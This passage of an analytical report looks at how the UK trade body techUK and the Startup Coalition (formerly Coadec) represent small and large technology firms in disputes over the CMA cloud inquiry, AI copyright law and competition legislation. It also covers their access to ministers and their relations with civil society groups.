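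Some challengers may have been unhappy but kept quiet. Ross told MPs that smaller firms were very careful about what evidence they submitted, because they often depended commercially on the larger companies. The same dependence could make a small firm reluctant to contradict a large one in a techUK working group. If so, techUK could adopt a position that favours large members without anyone there intending it.

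#### The cloud inquiry

The CMA's inquiry into cloud computing, which began in October 2023, divided the large companies. Amazon and Microsoft together had up to 80% of the UK market, according to Computing's *UK cloud market is not working, CMA warns*. Amazon and Google objected to Microsoft's software licences, which made some of its products more expensive to run on competing clouds. The Open Cloud Coalition, a lobby group that includes Google, told the CMA that such practices hurt SMEs in particular.

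techUK took no side between them. In techUK's *CMA publishes details of cloud market investigation*, it supported easier switching between providers but called for an "appropriate balance" with investment. By June 2024, in techUK's *CMA publishes updates on its cloud market investigation* (2024), it was mainly telling members to contact the CMA themselves. CCIA had the same difficulty and reported that its members held "diverse views".

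Silence usually helps whoever benefits from the existing market, which here meant Amazon and Microsoft. But it did not help Google, so techUK's silence is better evidence of a split among its large members than of loyalty to them. The comparison with the appeals standard is less flattering to techUK, which took a position there despite admitting that some members disagreed, but let disagreement keep it silent when Big Tech companies were on opposite sides. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, and the subjects differed in other ways.

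The CMA's final report nonetheless recommended that the regulator prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon Web Services should have strategic market status (Pinsent Masons, *CMA seeks to enhance competition and customer choice in UK cloud infrastructure*). The CMA later investigated Microsoft's business software, and 25 organisations supported designation (Adshead, 2026, *Overwhelming support for Microsoft SMS designation in CMA responses*). On 16 October 2026, it proposed designating Microsoft (CMA, 2026, *Proposed decision*). The final decision is due by 13 February 2027.

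### When techUK sides with small firms

techUK does sometimes support small firms against larger ones. In its analysis of the 2026 King's Speech, techUK welcomed a bill that would set a 60-day limit for paying invoices and allow fines for persistent late payers. It said large organisations' procurement cycles frequently held up the cash of growing technology firms. In its 2025 Budget submission, techUK (2025) asked for reforms to make public procurement more open to SMEs, which could cost its larger members some contracts.

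These positions are evidence against the claim that techUK always sides with its large members. They are weaker evidence about AI and competition, because late payment matters much less to Google than an order from the CMA.

### Contact with government

techUK's 47 ministerial engagements in 2025 come to almost one a week, on top of its 283 meetings with civil servants. In its membership brochure, techUK also counts 80 engagements with MPs, peers and other political figures. Besides this, techUK has a seat on the CMA's Growth and Investment Council, which it mentions in techUK's *CMA's Proposed Plan of Work 2025/26*.

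This much access does not prove influence, which means getting the government to do something it would not otherwise have done. Ministers may meet techUK to test an idea or to get a message to 1,142 companies at once. The brochure does not define "engagement", so a minister's speech at a techUK dinner might count the same as a private meeting. techUK had this access and still lost the copyright dispute. But a lobbyist can lose a public dispute and still change the wording of an obscure regulation, and nobody outside those 283 meetings can tell how often that happened.

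Big Tech companies also have their own access to ministers. *FOI2025-00300*, a release from the UK's technology department (DSIT), shows that Kyle met Amazon and Meta separately on 9 July 2024, five days after the general election, and Microsoft that September. Such companies don't need techUK to get their views to a minister, but it can make it look as if the rest of the industry agrees with them.

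techUK creates that appearance to varying degrees. In its Lords briefing on digital markets, it said that members had "no consistent view" on the government's appeals amendments, and it encouraged peers to speak to companies across the sector. It was less careful about copyright in March 2026, when it rejected the Lords committee's report. It wrote that "our members" had warned of the risks of not reforming the law, but did not mention that many of its members own copyrights.

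## How techUK relates to Coadec and civil society groups

techUK is not the only body that claims to speak for small technology firms. Coadec, now called Startup Coalition, speaks for startups, meaning young companies that hope to grow fast, usually with investors' money. Most startups are SMEs, but most SMEs are not startups. A 20-year-old IT contractor with 60 staff and no plans to expand has little use for a campaign about venture capital.

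Companies can authorise a body to represent them by joining it, paying it and voting for its leaders. techUK has that authority from its SME members, but most small technology firms have never joined. A body can also claim to represent companies that have done none of this, because it argues for what it thinks they need. Startup Coalition relies more on this kind of claim, saying that it knows what startups want.

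In the copyright dispute, Startup Coalition's support for an exception was the main sign that startups wanted one too. If large companies fund Startup Coalition, its agreement with techUK is weaker evidence of what small firms think.

### Coadec's history and funding

Mike Butcher of the news site TechCrunch and Jeff Lynn of the crowdfunding company Seedrs set up Coadec in 2010, according to FinSMEs' *Startup Manifesto Launches in the UK*. Lynn, in *Start-ups are at the heart of our growth story*, recalled that tech startups were then a "curious oddity" in East London. Coadec lay dormant for a while after its executive director left, and Guy Levin relaunched it in 2014 with 800 members (UKTN's *Guy Levin*, 2014). It has been called the Startup Coalition since June 2023 (FinTech Alliance's *Coadec rebrands as the Startup Coalition*, 2023).

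Coadec has taken money from Big Tech. Around 2014 its sponsors were Google, the software company Intuit, TechHub and iHorizon, according to FinSMEs. Startups could join free, according to Workspace's *UK startup*, so the companies that paid for Coadec were largely not the ones it spoke for. Google and Intuit are techUK members today. In its response to the CMA's cloud inquiry, Startup Coalition called itself an "independent advocacy group" but did not name its funders. It is unclear how much Google paid or who funds the group now.

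| | techUK | Startup Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 2002, as Intellect | 2010, as Coadec |
| Claims to speak for | The whole UK technology sector | Tech startups and growing young firms |
| Size | 1,142 members, 63% of them SMEs | About 4,000 startups in its "ecosystem" (2025) |
| Funding | Mainly members' subscriptions | Sponsors including Google (about 2014); now unclear |
| Role of small firms | One vote each and up to 10 board seats | Consultation, and founders on a steering board |

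Small firms seem to have more formal power in techUK than in the startup lobby. Levin planned to crowdsource ideas and hold workshops to find out what startups wanted, and more than 150 startups and venture capitalists backed Coadec's manifesto for the 2015 election. Coadec later added seven people from government, business and academia to its steering board (FF News' *Coadec, the Policy Voice of Britain's Tech Startups, Launches '12 Principles'*). Startup Coalition does not appear to have said whether startups can vote on its policies or remove its leaders.

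Startup Coalition's size is also hard to interpret. In 2023 it told MPs that it had over 2,000 startups in its network. It later told the CMA that it had over 2,500 "startups and investors", and by February 2025 the figure was about 4,000 startups. It did not explain what a company has to do to be counted.

### Copyright and AI legislation

The government's consultation on copyright offered four options, which its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* numbers 0 to 3. Option 0 would leave the law alone, option 1 would require licences in all cases, and option 2 would allow a broad exception for data mining. The government preferred option 3, the package with an opt-out, and techUK supported it. Startup Coalition preferred option 2, which would have put fewer conditions on AI developers than option 3.

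Vinous Ali, its deputy executive director, explained why to two Commons committees on 4 February 2025. Startups choosing where to build would compare Britain with countries that had permissive rules, such as the United States, Japan and Singapore. Ali also thought that the tools for opting out were not ready, and that startups would bear the cost of repeatedly checking who had opted out (Culture, Media and Sport Committee and Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)).

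The startup lobby was further from the creative industries than techUK was, and closer to Google and OpenAI, which also opposed option 3. Google has sponsored the lobby in the past, but startups that can't afford licences have their own reasons to want option 2, so the lobby's position is not evidence that Google influenced it.

Not all startups agreed with Ali. James Smith, the chief executive of Human Native AI, told the same hearing that Startup Coalition represented his company. Human Native AI ran a marketplace for licensed training data, and Smith wanted the government to support licensing. When the chair asked whether developers could technically identify every creative work in a model's training data, Ali said no and Smith said yes. Smith had a commercial interest in that answer, but he also described working with a very small British startup that was already paying for its data.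 Like techUK, Startup Coalition had taken one side in a disagreement among the companies it represented.

Ali and techUK's Antony Walker gave evidence together to the Communications and Digital Committee that December. Walker said techUK's members differed most on transparency. Ali said startups could not possibly provide enough detail to pay each creator individually.

By March 2026 Ali and Walker were writing together. Their City AM article, *The world is not waiting for Britain on AI*, came out on the day the government dropped its preferred option. They asked for rules that at least kept pace with other countries' rules, and cited both the American system and the EU's exception with an opt-out. That wording let them avoid choosing between options 2 and 3.

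The two organisations are also connected through Ali, who used to lead techUK's domestic policy work, according to Praetura's *Get to know Startup Coalition*. This is weak evidence of coordination, because lobbyists often move between trade bodies and Ali still disagreed with techUK in public. The joint article nevertheless helped techUK by putting a startup group's name beside its own.

Ali has argued that Britain should not demand more AI transparency than the EU does, and that Parliament should not legislate on AI before startups have affordable ways to comply. Ali told the Lords committee that a startup could be liable for information inside another company's model without being able to test it. Ali described the startup's side of the problem more clearly than techUK has, but did not ask Parliament to make the model's developer pay.

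### Competition law

Startup Coalition supported the aim of the digital markets bill in 2023 but was mainly worried about investment and takeovers. Under the bill, a company with strategic market status would have to report to the regulator when it held 15% of another firm's shares. Startup Coalition wanted to raise the threshold to 25%, so that Big Tech would be less likely to have to report its venture investments. It also wanted the CMA to review fewer mergers between startups, because founders and investors often make their money by selling the company.

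Startup Coalition's example of a bad intervention was the CMA's investigation of the merger between Seedrs and Crowdcube, which the two companies abandoned in 2021 while the investigation was under way. Startup Coalition did not mention that Lynn, its co-founder, had also co-founded Seedrs. The example may still be fair, but MPs could have judged it better if they had known.

Startup Coalition's evidence did not address the standard of appeal. In October 2023, 16 organisations signed Which?'s *Letter to Prime Minister Regarding the Digital Markets Unit*, urging him to leave judicial review as it was. The signatories included the consumer group Which?, the search engine DuckDuckGo and the travel site Skyscanner, but not techUK or Startup Coalition.

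Kelkoo, a price comparison company that blamed Google for ruining its business, also signed. Its representative, Richard Stables, had already told MPs, "If you move from JR, you might as well go home" (Hansard's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2023)). Kelkoo wanted the regulator to restrain Google as quickly as possible, whereas a startup might hope that Google would invest in it or buy it. A body that represents startups therefore doesn't necessarily represent Big Tech's challengers, which in this case represented themselves.

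In the cloud inquiry, Startup Coalition took a clearer position than techUK, which avoided taking sides. Startup Coalition welcomed the CMA's scrutiny but opposed limits on discounts and free credits for startups. Free credits make it much cheaper to start a company, though they may also tie it to one provider. To show the value of cloud computing, it cited an Accenture report from the website of Amazon, one of the market's leading suppliers.

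### Civil society groups

Civil society here means research institutes, digital rights groups, trade unions and creators' organisations. techUK meets some of them at events such as its Digital Ethics Summit. Walker told the Lords committee in December 2025 that he had also met representatives of individual creators and small rights holders the week before. He thought they had made a valid point about the need to convince their members that licensing could work. These contacts don't commit anyone to a policy.

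Creators' organisations were nonetheless techUK's most effective opponents on AI. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition, with more than 70 members, campaigned to protect copyright and develop a market in licences. Its members include some AI businesses, so the dispute was not simply between creators and technology companies. In September 2025 the music body BPI, the British Copyright Council and other creative organisations wrote to the prime minister arguing that human rights law protects copyright as a possession (AOP (2025)).

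Digital rights groups have tended to argue about other issues. In EFF's *Civil Society Letter to UK Home Secretary*, more than 30 civil society groups and academics warned ministers about the law enforcement powers in the Data (Use and Access) Bill. techUK was on the other side, telling the technology secretary in May 2025 that it and its members supported the bill, but its letter was mainly about copyright, not the police.

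Critics also complain about access to ministers. Matt Rogerson of the Financial Times told MPs in February 2025 that none of the British content companies had met the science secretary, Peter Kyle, according to The Critic's *You wouldn't steal an internet*. Kyle had already met three Big Tech companies, but not through techUK, so techUK does not explain the difference in access.

#### The letter of July 2026

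In July 2026, 16 organisations wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, about Britain's dependence on a few large American technology firms. Article 19, a group that campaigns for freedom of expression, published the letter. The other signatories included Open Rights Group, Good Law Project, Global Justice Now, the think tank Common Wealth and Movement for an Open Web, which had also signed the 2023 letter on appeals. The author Adele Zeynep Walton signed as an individual, and no trade unions signed.

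They made three main requests:

- **Competition:** The government should encourage the CMA to use its powers against dominant firms. The signatories complained that the CMA had failed to act meaningfully on cloud computing.
- **Dependence:** Ministers should adopt a "Tech Sovereignty Strategy" to support domestic companies, and publish their full analysis of the risks. They should also require AI data centres to run on renewable energy around the clock.
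- **Procurement:** Public bodies should buy more from British and open alternatives. The NHS should end its contract with the American company Palantir for its Federated Data Platform.

The signatories did not mention techUK. They called their position "anti-monopoly" rather than "anti-tech", and some of what they wanted would help techUK's smaller British members win public contracts from its larger American ones. The letter is therefore evidence of opposition to Big Tech but not to techUK. Their complaint about the CMA has weakened because the CMA proposed in October to give Microsoft strategic market status.

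### Seats on official advisory bodies

In its annual report, techUK lists six official or sector bodies to which its directors won appointment in 2025:

- the Defence Industrial Joint Council
- the Women in Tech Taskforce
- the Digital Inclusion Action Committee
- the Smart Data Council
- the Bank of England's AI Consortium
- the Satellite Applications Catapult Advisory Group

Only the Bank of England's consortium is specifically about AI. techUK doesn't name the directors or the other members, so it's unclear from the list whether industry outnumbers civil society on these bodies. Consumer groups and charities would be obvious candidates for the committees on digital inclusion and smart data.

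The Digital Economy Council advised the government on technology policy. *Digital Economy Council*, a government page from late 2022 or early 2023, lists 29 members besides the two ministers, including Julian David for techUK and Dom Hallas for Coadec. Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and an Alphabet company also had representatives on it, so techUK's largest members could speak both through techUK and for themselves.

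Only one council member, Helen Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute, came from a university. None came from a digital rights group, a trade union or a creators' organisation, and none of the 16 organisations behind the July 2026 letter had a seat. This is partly because the government set up the council to draw on the expertise of industry and the wider technology community. But its advice could affect people who had no representative on the council.

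### techUK as a convener

techUK calls itself a "trusted intermediary" between industry and government. It can gather companies, officials and critics in one room, which saves a regulator from approaching hundreds of firms separately. When techUK launched a report on regulation in May 2025, the speaker was Kate Jones, head of the forum through which Britain's digital regulators cooperate. Jones (2025), in *techUK pro-growth regulation report launch*, said that the regulators wanted more dialogue with industry and were particularly conscious of the need to reach smaller firms.

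Walker made a similar case on copyright. He told the Lords committee that the two sides had spent a year in a standoff and needed to get "around the table". In March 2026, techUK again offered to work with the creative industries, though it rejected the committee's recommendations.

The objection is that whoever convenes a meeting can also choose what it discusses. Walker wanted to discuss how an exception, an opt-out and transparency could together create a market for licences. Many creators objected to the exception itself, so they would have had to concede their main point before discussing how to make it work. When the committee's chair told Walker that the government had moved on from that package, he replied that the package was still relevant.

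Convening did not decide the outcome here. By September 2026, Beeban Kidron and Ed Newton-Rex, who had helped stop the government's AI copyright plan, were warning Australia against a similar one (Stan (2026), in *UK campaigners who beat AI copyright plan warn Australia*).
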